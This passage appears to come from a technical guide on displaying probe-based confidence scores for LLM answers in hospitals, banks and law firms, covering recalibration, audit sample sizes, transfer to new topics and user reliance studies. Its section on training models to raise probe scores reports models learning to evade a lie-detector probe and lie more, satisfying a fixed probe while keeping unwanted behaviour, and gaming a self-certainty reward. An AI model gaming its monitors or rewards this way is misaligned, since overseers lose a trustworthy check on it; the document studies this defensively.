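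At the clinic, the overall odds that an answer is correct are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If the probe ranks answers as well as before, the likelihood ratio is still 4/9. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.67 to 1, so only 40% of the answers labeled 80% are correct. The 95% band has odds of 19 to 1 on the wards and a likelihood ratio of 19/9. At the clinic, its odds are 3.17 to 1, or about 76%.

The same result in counts, for 1,000 answers in each place and bands of a plausible size:

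| | Wards: right | Wards: wrong | Clinic: right | Clinic: wrong | Clinic: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 900 | 100 | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| 95% band | 380 | 20 | 253 | 80 | 76% |
| 80% band | 80 | 20 | 53 | 80 | 40% |

AUROC doesn't detect this because it doesn't depend on the proportions of right and wrong answers, which are all that has changed. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) examines the same problem in credit risk and offers a useful test. If the AUROC has changed, something other than the base rate has changed too.

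A developer can correct the percentages without changing the probe. The clinic's overall odds are a sixth of the wards' (1.5 against 9), so the developer divides every band's odds by six. This lowers the 80% band to 40% (odds of 4 to 0.67) and the 95% band to 76% (odds of 19 to 3.17). The correction needs both base rates, and the developer has to estimate the clinic's from checked answers. Checking 100 random answers would put it between roughly 50% and 70%, which puts the corrected 80% band anywhere from 31% to 51%. The correction also cannot change scores of exactly 0% or 100%, which isotonic regression often produces. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out this limit for zero probabilities.

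In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) found a similar error in a model that estimates the chance of disease from a heart tracing. They tested it on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. For aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, its average prediction was 40%, but only 5% of the patients had the condition. The model still ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78. Its predictions were nearly as inflated on its own benchmark, so the move to a new hospital did not cause the error. Adjusting the odds by how common each condition was in the training data largely corrected the predictions, without using any diagnoses from the new hospital.

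The correction can also fail, because it assumes that the probe gives right answers the same spread of scores in both places, and likewise for wrong answers. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a rule for diagnosing leg clots that doctors had developed in hospital care. In primary care, the rule missed more clots and raised more false alarms, so its likelihood ratios had changed along with the base rate. A hospital should therefore use the correction as a stopgap and check the bands at each new site.

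### Refitting after a model update

A probe has one weight for each activation, so the old probe cannot run on a new model with a different number of activations. If the developer only fine-tunes the existing model, the old probe still produces percentages, but nothing on the screen shows that they may be wrong.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how much updates to two small models weakened probes that detect things like personal data and harmful requests. Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and in about 14% the AUROC ended below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a loss of 0.08 to 0.10 after small safety updates to a 3-billion-parameter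 model.

Some updates do less harm to probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes transferred to models that developers had fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. Duan realigned the new activations with the old ones without using any labels, which repaired all 111 damaged cases that needed it. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that simple difference-of-averages probes transferred best when switching to an unrelated model.

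These repairs are less useful for a score that estimates correctness. A request for personal data is still a request for personal data when a new model reads it, but a new model writes new answers and makes different mistakes. Realignment might recover the ranking without new labels, but it can't measure how often the new model is right. If an update raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, a band labelled 80% should now be labelled 89%, assuming its likelihood ratio stays the same. The developer has to collect and mark fresh answers after each update and fit the conversion again, even if the old weights still work.

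Customers of a commercial assistant may not know when the percentages need refitting. A hospital's contract should require the vendor to announce model changes and to withdraw the percentages until it has refitted them.

### Checking a random sample

The percentage can also become less accurate while the model stays the same, for example when a new clinic starts asking different questions. Somebody has to keep checking answers to notice this. Relying on the answers that users have already checked would give a biased sample, because doctors tend to check the ones that look odd.

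Suppose 1,000 answers fall in the 90% band and 900 are right. If doctors check 50 of the 100 wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones, the band appears to be 47% accurate. If they checked mostly familiar answers, the band could look more accurate than it is. Otabor's team faced a related limit, since their data included only patients whom doctors had sent for a heart ultrasound.

To fix this, software should pick answers at random, before anyone has judged them, and send them to a pharmacist. If the assistant withholds low-scoring answers, the software should sample those as well. Users' reports are still useful for finding new kinds of error, but they should not count toward the accuracy figure.

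Each check takes a professional's time, so the sample should be no larger than necessary. Suppose the hospital wants to know if a band that was 90% accurate has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The usual formula for the number of answers is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]²

The normal distribution gives 1.645 for the 5% and 0.842 for the 80%. The square roots are 0.3 and 0.4, so the numerator is 1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4 = 0.830. Dividing by 0.1 gives 8.30, and squaring gives about 69.

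The hospital therefore checks 69 random answers from the band. About 7 will be wrong if the band is still 90% accurate, and about 14 if it has fallen to 80%. A workable rule is to raise the alarm at 12 or more wrong answers. The formula is an approximation. Calculated exactly, this rule has a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of catching the fall.

Five bands would need 345 checks. If each band has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one per audit is about 23%, so a single alarm should lead to a second sample before anyone changes the display. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 250 checks per band. Few hospitals will do that many every month, and a small clinic may not produce enough answers. Two or three wide bands are easier to keep accurate than a display of every percentage from 1 to 99.

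Hospitals will probably also need to adjust the system soon after launch. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes two screening services that set the AI's threshold from historical data. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, more than planned. The team reset the thresholds using the new data, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, respectively. The mix of women screened varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect.

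### Training the model to raise its probe score

Training the model to score higher on a correctness probe could reduce errors, but it could also make the score useless, because training can raise the probe's weighted sum of activations without improving the answer. In the earlier example with three activations, the answer at 43% had h = (−1.0, 1.0, 0.5). Raising the first activation from −1.0 to 1.0 adds 1.6 to the sum and lifts the score to 79%. If the later layers make little use of that activation, the dose shown to the user stays the same.

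A direction in a model's activations can predict errors without controlling them. When *Detection Without Correction* (2026) pushed the activations of seven models along the direction that a probe used to detect invented facts, none of the wrong answers became correct.

In experiments, training with a lie detector has made models either honest or better at evading the detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a probe as the lie detector while preparing training data. The training rewarded undetected lies most and truthful replies less, and it penalized lies that the detector caught. When the model learned from its own replies, it sometimes learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. It became honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong penalty kept the model close to the original. When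 it learned from a fixed set of replies, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared fixed probes with probes that the researchers kept refitting during training. The model quickly learned to satisfy a fixed probe while keeping the unwanted behavior. When they kept refitting the probe, the model's behavior improved, and a newly trained probe could still read the property from the activations about as well as before.

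The most relevant positive result is in *Features as Rewards* (2026), where Prasad, Watts and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model to correct or retract its invented details. The reward came from probes reading a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could raise it only by changing its text, not by shifting its own activations. The full system reduced invented details by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model inventing less on its own. The rest came from corrections the system made while the model wrote. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original, though Prasad and colleagues say further training might change this.

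Work on a related reward suggests that longer training is a concern. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewarded a model for self-certainty, a measure computed from its token probabilities, and reported stable training. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) trained for longer with the same method. Accuracy rose at first, but in two small models it later fell to zero on a set of math problems while self-certainty kept rising. A user shown self-certainty as a confidence score would have seen it rise even as the model got all of those problems wrong.

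Training on probe scores therefore looks workable if the probe reads a frozen copy of the model or the developer keeps refitting it, and risky otherwise. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this kind of research, but says the strongest concern is that developers lose the probe as an independent test of the model. That loss also matters when users see the score, so a developer who trains on a probe should not show users its score until people have graded new answers from the trained model and confirmed that the score bands are still accurate.

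A safer way to train a model to state accurate confidence is to base its reward on whether its answer was right. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model that states confidence p gets a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If its true chance of being right is q, its average reward is 2qp − p², which is highest when p equals q. With a true chance of 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while overstating it as 95% gives 0.24. This training cut the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) used a similar reward and got better calibration than separate classifiers trained to score the answers. A developer who can retrain the model may therefore get a usable percentage without a probe, although that percentage needs the same audits.

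## Testing the score on new topics, wording and tasks

Users soon ask an assistant kinds of questions its developer never tested. Suppose a hospital trains a probe on dosing questions its doctors typed in full sentences. Within a month, nurses are pasting in shorthand from patients' charts, the kidney clinic has started using the assistant, and somebody asks it to summarize discharge letters. The screen still shows a percentage each time, but users can't tell from it whether the probe works on that kind of question.

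A developer can look for this problem by starting near the training data and moving away from it in steps:

- **Same data:** new questions of the same kind, from the same source.
- **New wording:** the same kind of question in another style.
- **New specialty:** kidney disease instead of heart disease, or tax law instead of contracts.
- **New dataset:** questions on the same subject that other people wrote for another purpose.
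- **New task:** summarizing a document, for example, instead of answering a question.

### A medical probe tested step by step

Most studies change more than one of topic, wording and task at once, so it is unclear which change caused a poor result. Nishant Mishra and two colleagues at Amsterdam UMC changed them separately in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and internet slang. One question became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in shorthand and "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" in slang.

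The researchers showed each of the 4,000 texts to a model and asked whether the answer was medically correct. The probe read the activations at the last token of that request. They trained it on 400 of the questions in textbook prose and tested it on the other 100, using four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. These are the averages over the four models:

| What changed | AUROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
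| Nothing (new questions in textbook prose) | 0.78 | |
| Wording: patient's language | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Wording: internet slang | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Wording: clinical shorthand | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Specialty | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Dataset: MMLU-medical | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Dataset: MedMCQA | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Clinical shorthand caused the largest loss of the three new styles, and it is also the style busy hospital staff are most likely to use. The average loss over the three styles was about 0.10, but this is probably too optimistic because Mishra's team picked the best layer separately for each model and style, using the test questions themselves. A hospital has to pick one layer before it knows how people will write. When the team chose the layer using textbook prose alone, the average loss rose to 0.16, which is larger than the loss on MMLU-medical, where they had also fixed the layer beforehand.

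Training on all four styles raised AUROC by about 0.06 on the new styles, and by more than 0.12 on shorthand for two of the models. It lowered AUROC on textbook prose by at most 0.03. A developer who expects shorthand should therefore include some in the training data.

The team also tested the score on 84 questions that members of the public had posted on Reddit and clinicians had answered. Its AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.68 for the two larger models, about the same as on Claude's imitations of patients. For the two smaller models, they were 0.61 and 0.54. Claude still wrote the right and wrong answers for this test, so only the questions were written entirely by people.

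A change of specialty mattered least. The team trained probes on seven specialties, tested them on eight others and repeated this with five random splits. The average loss was small, but results varied widely by specialty. Across all the models and styles, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology. The probes did at least as well on questions about rare diseases as on those about common ones, though there were only 38 rare-disease questions and the researchers found them with a list of keywords. Even if that result holds up, the percentages would still need correcting for a rare-disease clinic.

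The largest loss came on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. To check whether the format caused the loss, the team had Claude turn 100 of the short questions into longer patient stories like those in MedQA, without changing the answers. The AUROC stayed at 0.56. By elimination, they concluded that the loss probably came from how the exam's writers write wrong answers.

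Another result in the same paper suggests a different explanation. When Claude rewrote the answers as well as the questions, the MedQA probe scored 0.73 on MedMCQA, almost as well as on MedQA. Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, and word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten texts. A probe trained and tested on MedQA's original answers, where length barely predicts correctness, scored 0.65. So the probe does detect something besides length, but the 0.78 in the first row of the table may be inflated. Part of the 0.21 loss could come from the move away from Claude's prose rather than from the change of exam.

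All of these probes scored answers that somebody else had supplied, but an assistant's probe has to score the assistant's own answers. The assistant's mistakes may look quite different from the wrong answers an examiner writes.

### Percentages, cutoffs and confident errors

The percentages were less reliable than the ranking. Averaged over the four models and four styles, the ECE was 0.34 before any correction, 0.23 after isotonic regression and 0.14 after Platt scaling. Only one of the 16 combinations got below 0.05. However, the test used only about 100 texts, split into ten bands, so even a perfectly calibrated score would show an ECE of roughly 0.09 by chance. The raw scores were clearly unusable, but the error remaining after correction is harder to judge.

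A cutoff that works for one style can fail for another. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the raw score that best separated right answers from wrong ones was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' language, 1.00 on shorthand and 0.04 on slang. If a hospital showed a warning whenever the score was below 0.64, patients who write plainly would see many wrong answers without a warning, and those who use slang would see warnings on many correct ones. The cutoffs vary partly because the raw scores cluster near 0 and 1. Using a cutoff of 0.5 for every style lowered accuracy on the new styles by only 3 to 6 percentage points, compared with the best cutoff for each.

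Mishra's team also compared the probe with self-evaluation, meaning the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked if the answer is correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.05 higher on the two smaller models but almost the same on the two larger ones. When the style changed, AUROC fell by 0.06 for self-evaluation and 0.10 for the probe. The model computes the self-evaluation probability in the same pass that produces the activations, so it needs no extra pass. This is another reason to try the yes/no probabilities before training a probe.

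The researchers then read the Llama probe's most confident mistakes, eight of each kind for every style, and found three patterns:

- **Certainty in both directions.** On a question about p-values, the probe gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the right one 0.003. Platt scaling softened these to 0.80 and 0.25, but the wrong answer still ranked higher.
- **Plausible but wrong.** A 62-year-old had worsening pain in the finger joints. The wrong answer blamed the immune system, which would fit rheumatoid arthritis, but the patient had osteoarthritis. The probe scored it 1.000. This was the most common pattern in patients' language and slang.
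- **Correct denials.** The right answer to another question said that a drug was *not* the likely cause of a symptom, and the probe scored it 0.000.

The second pattern is the most worrying for patients, who are the least able to notice a plausible mistake. The third matters because much medical and legal advice is negative, such as "do not take these together" or "this clause does not apply". A developer should include many correct negative answers in both the training and test data.

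### New tasks and longer answers

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes and tested them on data further from the training data. They released their tests as a software library called ProbeDrift. They measured performance with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which shows how much the remaining answers improve as a system discards those with the lowest scores.

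Suppose there are four answers and, from the lowest score to the highest, they are wrong, right, wrong and right. The table shows the share of correct answers left as the system rejects them one by one:

| Answers kept | This score | Perfect ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 66.7% | 79.2% | 50% |

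The PRR is the score's gain over random ranking, divided by the gain of a perfect ranking:

PRR = (66.7 − 50) / (79.2 − 50) ≈ 0.57

A perfect score has a PRR of 1, a useless one has a PRR of 0, and one that ranks answers backwards has a negative PRR. AUROC uses a different scale, on which a useless score gets 0.5. The same four answers have an AUROC of 0.75.

Stacey and colleagues varied the source of the training data but kept its size at 1,800 examples. The table compares their best plain probe with sequence probability. The probe is a small neural network that reads the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities over the whole answer. Each figure is an average over three test sets.

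| Probe trained on | Short answers: probe | Short answers: sequence probability | Long answers: probe | Long answers: sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Nine other datasets, several tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
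| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe beat sequence probability only when its training data came from the same dataset as the test. Sequence probability needs no training data, so its PRR stays at 0.57. On Gemma 2 9B, sequence probability scored higher even when the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, with 0.64 against 0.58. Performance also depends on how a developer combines the token probabilities. The geometric mean, which produced the doctor's 82% at the start, had a PRR of only 0.45 on the Llama answers.

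The lowest short-answer figure, 0.26, came from training on a single dataset of the same task. That dataset contained medical questions, while the test sets contained trivia, science questions and questions about a passage. Training on summaries of chat conversations, a different task, worked slightly better (0.32). Knowing that a vendor trained its probe on "question answering" therefore gives a customer little reason to expect it to work on their own questions.

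On long answers, the probe was close to chance unless it was trained and tested on the same dataset, but the labels may be partly responsible. They came from a small language model that scored how well each answer agreed with a reference. When GPT-5 supplied the labels for both training and testing, a probe on long biomedical answers had a PRR of 0.69 when trained on the same dataset, 0.31 when trained on nine other datasets and 0.46 when trained on a different task. These drops were slightly larger than with the small model's labels, but the probe started from a higher PRR and kept more of it (45% and 67%, compared with 10% and 49%). But when the researchers tested the probe trained on GPT-5's labels against the small model's labels, its PRR was below zero even on the same dataset, so the two sets of labels differ on which long answers are good.

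One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of long summaries by hand, but this didn't settle which labels to trust. Neither set agreed closely with the researcher's judgements, though GPT-5's did somewhat better. The "long" summaries also averaged only 37 words, while an assistant's reply to a doctor could easily run to several hundred.

The researchers also tested the published probe from Obeso's team, which had a PRR of 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. To do this, they had to treat each answer as a single phrase. The probe isn't meant to be used that way, so these results reflect the unintended use more than the probe's quality.

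Some design choices matter much more on new data than on familiar data, so a developer who tests only on familiar questions could easily consider them unimportant. Across six models, reading the middle layer rather than the last one raised the PRR from 0.55 to 0.59 on familiar data and from 0.05 to 0.20 on a different task. Averaging the activations over the whole answer, rather than reading only its last token, raised the PRR from 0.57 to 0.59 on familiar data and from 0.08 to 0.20 on the different task. Four times as much training data hardly helped, so the source of the examples seems to matter more than their number.

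### Why a probe fails to transfer

A linear probe is a direction in the space of activations. It works on a new task only if right and wrong answers differ along the same direction there. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes on seven datasets and compared their directions. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for two sets of general-knowledge questions, and probes transferred well between them. It was below 0.5 for most other pairs, and the directions for biology and for mathematics were largely unlike the others.

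"Orthogonal" overstates this, because it means a similarity of 0, and a similarity of 0.5 is still considerable overlap. Similarity also explained only about a third of the variation in how well probes transferred. A more convincing test combined the directions from the other six tasks into a probe for the new task, using labeled answers from the new task to find the best proportions. This probe still did worse than one trained directly on the new task. The difference between right and wrong answers on that task therefore seems to lie partly outside any combination of the other six directions.

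Adding the new task to the training data almost completely solved the problem, but training on the other six tasks together did not, and neither did using a more complex probe. A single probe trained on all seven tasks performed nearly as well as the seven specialized probes. So a developer can probably cover several topics with one probe, but needs marked answers from each topic.

A probe can also appear to work across several tasks when it only detects which task an answer comes from. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth, a benchmark that mixes question answering, summarizing and turning structured data into text. On answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a leading detector that reads a model's internals had an AUROC of 0.73. The researchers compared it with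 a rule that flagged only the data-to-text answers, and flagged all of them. The rule scored 0.71, because 86% of the data-to-text answers contained invented material, compared with about half of the others. Within the three tasks, the detector scored only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58.

A bank could make the same mistake. Suppose its assistant answers 100 questions about fees and gets 5 wrong, then answers 100 about tax and gets 50 wrong. If every fee answer got the same high score and every tax answer the same low score, the AUROC over all 200 answers would be 0.78. Within each topic it would be 0.50, so the score couldn't help a banker tell a right tax answer from a wrong one. A buyer should ask for the AUROC on each topic separately, including for the observer probes from Rathmayr's team, because they were tested on the same benchmark.

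Dubanowska and colleagues also trained simple probes on RAGTruth and tested them on another set of questions about supplied passages. Although the tasks were fairly similar, the AUROC of the linear probes fell to between 0.51 and 0.54, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Evidence that probes can transfer

Some probes carry over to new material. One that Kyriakou's team trained on French still worked on Spanish questions, so changing the language may do little harm when the kind of question stays the same.

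Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. The probes worked well above chance on trivia and on exam questions in 57 subjects. On the exam questions, they generally did better than probes trained on such questions, which is evidence against the idea that every task needs its own direction. Simple statements with clear labels may give a cleaner training signal than a mixture of difficult exam questions.

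A probe that transfers better than chance can still be too weak to use. Bao and colleagues used their probe to choose which of a model's trivia answers to keep. Of all the answers, 55% were right. They kept 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right. For every 100 answers, 45 of which were wrong, this removed about 16 wrong answers and 4 right ones, leaving 29 wrong answers. A law firm that approved citations using a probe with the same error rate would approve nearly two thirds of the bad ones.

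Bao's team also found better transfer in more capable models. They trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negated ones, such as statements that a city is *not* in a given country. The probes failed on all six topics with the weakest model, Llama 2 7B, but worked on four with Llama 3.1 8B and on all six with the 70-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions. This fits the medical probe's trouble with correct denials on a model of 8 billion parameters. But the team counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and the facts were much simpler than a patient's case.

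The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Bao's and Mishra's teams mostly gave the model answers to judge, while Stacey's and Azizian's had it write its own. A two-word answer is less likely to mix true and false claims than a paragraph is. The results also depend on who labels the answers and on what counts as success. No two papers that Stacey's team surveyed used the same combination of new datasets. Together, the results suggest that a probe often keeps some ability to rank answers when the wording or specialty changes, that the loss on a new dataset is hard to predict, and that a developer should assume the probe will fail on a new task.

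None of these studies reports separate results for legal or financial text. Bao's exam questions include law and accounting, but the published scores combine all 57 subjects. Obeso's probe was trained on data that included legal prompts, so its results don't show how well a probe works on law without that training. Bao's and Obeso's teams used models of 70 billion parameters, and the others used models of 14 billion or fewer. The leading commercial models are far more capable. If the trend with capability continues, probes may transfer better on those models, but only the companies that run them can test this.

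### When to show no score

Developers should therefore list the topics on which they have tested the score, detect questions on other topics, and show no score for them.

Each entry on the list should specify who is asking, the task, the style, the language and the type of answer, because "medicine" alone is too broad. An entry might read "dosing questions from hospital doctors about adult patients, in full sentences or chart shorthand, with answers of up to 100 words". Each entry should also give the date of the test, the model version, the number of answers marked, the AUROC within that topic and the share of right answers in each score band. If the AUROC is close to 0.5 or the shares don't match the bands, the topic stays off the list.

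Setting a stricter cutoff is a poor substitute for such testing. Azizian and colleagues tried to limit how often a probe approves wrong answers on a task it has never seen, aiming for at most 30%. An ordinary probe approved 34% of the wrong answers on average, and over 69% in the worst fifth of the tests. Their most cautious method approved only 9% of the wrong answers, but also only 24% of the right ones, compared with 52% for the ordinary probe. At that rate, a doctor would see about three out of four correct answers marked as doubtful and would learn little from the marks.

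Detecting an untested topic is sometimes easy. The bank knows whether a question came from its mortgage page or its tax page, and the hospital knows which clinic is logged in. An ordinary text classifier can usually tell a request for a summary from a question about a dose. Activations also differ by task. In the data of Azizian and colleagues, activations from different tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between tasks was more visible than the difference between right and wrong answers. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe that identified the data-to-text task without error, although those prompts were in a special format that makes them easy to recognize.

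When questions don't resemble anything in particular, a developer can measure how far their activations lie from those of the training data. The usual measure is Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if the training examples rarely vary in that direction. Stacey and colleagues used it to decide how much weight to give the probe. They ranked each new question's distance among those of the training examples, from 0 for the nearest to 1 for the farthest. A question ranked at 0 got half its score from the probe and half from sequence probability. The probe's share fell to 30% at a rank of 0.2 and was zero from 0.5 upwards.

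On short answers, this combination had a PRR of 0.66 on familiar data and at least 0.57 on new data, and it matched or beat either score alone. On long answers it was close to chance on new data, because it fell back on sequence probability, which was useless there. It also needs a batch of answers to compare, whereas an assistant has to score them one at a time. A developer could solve this by comparing each answer with a stored set.

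Their cutoff, the median distance in the training data, would also be too strict for a display. About half of ordinary questions lie farther out than that, so the hospital would hide the score on half the questions it had tested. A cutoff at the 95th percentile would hide it on about 5%, but would show the score on more unfamiliar questions.

Checking whether a text looks unfamiliar can also show that something has changed, but not whether the probe still works. Mishra's team measured how unusual each text looked to a language model and noted the range that covers 90% of the original MedQA questions. Only 0.5% of the slang fell within that range, along with 2.4% of the shorthand and 2.4% of MedMCQA. A filter based on this range would hide the score for nearly all of these texts, although the probe's AUROC was 0.70 on slang and only 0.56 on MedMCQA. The filter would still show the score for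 three quarters of the questions in patients' language, where the best cutoff had moved from 0.64 to 0.97.

The probe's own score also cannot show that a question is outside its range. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) gave 16 models statements about things that do not exist, such as an invented drug for an invented disease. No model could have learned whether these were true. Common probes still labeled many of them true or false with high confidence, even after the researchers added a statistical method that lets a probe abstain. A probe trained with a third category, for statements that are neither true nor false, did much better. A patient who misspells a drug's name could trigger the same error, so a developer should also test the probe on invented drugs, cases and funds.

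None of these studies measured a topic detector on questions from an assistant's real users, so each developer has to do that. Suppose a hospital's assistant gets 1,000 questions a week, 50 of them outside the tested topics. If the detector catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, 5 questions outside the tested topics still get a score each week, and about 48 questions on tested topics lose theirs. Most hospitals would find that acceptable, because a doctor without a score can still check the answer in the usual way. The hospital has to read a random sample of the questions that got a score to estimate how many the detector missed.

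When the detector flags a question, the screen should show a notice that the score has not been tested on this topic. A low percentage would be misleading because the answer may well be right, and users could mistake a blank space for approval. Showing token probability as a percentage would not solve the problem, because the conversion requires answers from the same topic that have been marked right or wrong. Token probability may still rank short answers, which would help in choosing what a pharmacist checks first.

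The developer can also use the flagged questions to choose which topic to add next. If 40 a week come from the kidney clinic, pharmacists can mark those answers until there are enough to retrain the probe and test it on a separate set. If the new topic passes, the developer adds it to the list. The developer should then rerun the tests for the old topics before turning the score on, because retraining changes the probe's weights for every topic.

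## What people do when they see a confidence score

Suppose the hospital shows the score only on topics it has tested, and the percentages there match outcomes. The score is still useless if it does not change what the doctor does, and harmful if it makes her check less. Experiments on displayed confidence measure up to four outcomes:

- **Trust:** how much people say they trust the system, usually on a scale of 1 to 5.
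- **Agreement:** how often their final decision matches the AI's.
- **Checking:** how long they look, or which sources they open.
- **Accuracy:** how often their final decision is right.

Only the accuracy of the doctor's final decisions directly affects the patient, and other measures, such as how often she agrees with the model, can change without it. Suppose a new display leads her to accept five right answers she would have overruled and five wrong ones she would have corrected. She agrees with the model ten more times and makes as many errors as before.

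### Why better-placed trust may not improve decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made a prediction and then chose between it and the AI model's. Half the workers saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and these figures were well calibrated.

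Workers who saw no confidence score chose the AI's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence. Workers who saw the score chose the AI much more often when its confidence was above 80%, even if they had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing the AI's prediction. But the final decisions of workers who saw the score were no more accurate than those of workers who didn't.

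Zhang and colleagues think this happened because people and the AI found the same cases hard. The workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The workers were also less accurate at every level of confidence, so they had no better prediction to offer when the AI was unsure.

Suppose an assistant answers 200 dosing questions, 100 of them marked 95% and 100 marked 55%, and both labels are accurate. On her own, a doctor would get 90 of the first hundred right and 50 of the second. Her results depend on what she does with the low-scoring answers:

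| What the doctor does | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Follows the assistant every time | 95 + 55 = 150 |
| Follows it at 95%, uses her own judgement at 55% | 95 + 50 = 145 |
| Follows it at 95%, opens a drug reference at 55% and gets 80 right | 95 + 80 = 175 |

In the second row her trust follows the score perfectly, and she does slightly worse than if she had ignored it. The gain in the third row comes from the drug reference. A score can therefore improve decisions if it prompts people to check information that the AI lacks or has misused. Zhang's team gave some workers a fact the AI lacked, the person's marital status, but it made no significant difference. The study was too small to rule out a gain of a few percentage points.

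A newer experiment with a language model had a similar result. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of every ten AI answers were right. Each group of 20 saw a different display:

| Display | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
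|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities corrected more wrong answers than those who saw only the answer, but they also rejected more right ones, by the same margin. They seem to have become more skeptical in general. The groups were small, so the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. If they are real, the same shift would do more damage with a better assistant, because there would be more right answers to reject. With one that is right 90% of the time, it would lower final accuracy from 59% to 53%.

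On LSAT questions, people who saw the AI's explanations did best, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. A reader can follow a logical argument and notice where it fails, but explanations of visual puzzles may be harder to check. On those puzzles, people who saw explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for people who saw probabilities. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and final accuracy was similar whichever display people saw.

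Explanations are riskier when the reader cannot judge them at all. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high school graduates an AI's answers to science problems that were too hard for most of them. Their results imply the following rates of acceptance:

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
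| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Explanations that only defended the answer made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Commercial assistants usually include this kind of explanation in their replies, so a low score would have to offset the persuasive text beside it. None of these experiments showed people both a low score and this kind of explanation.

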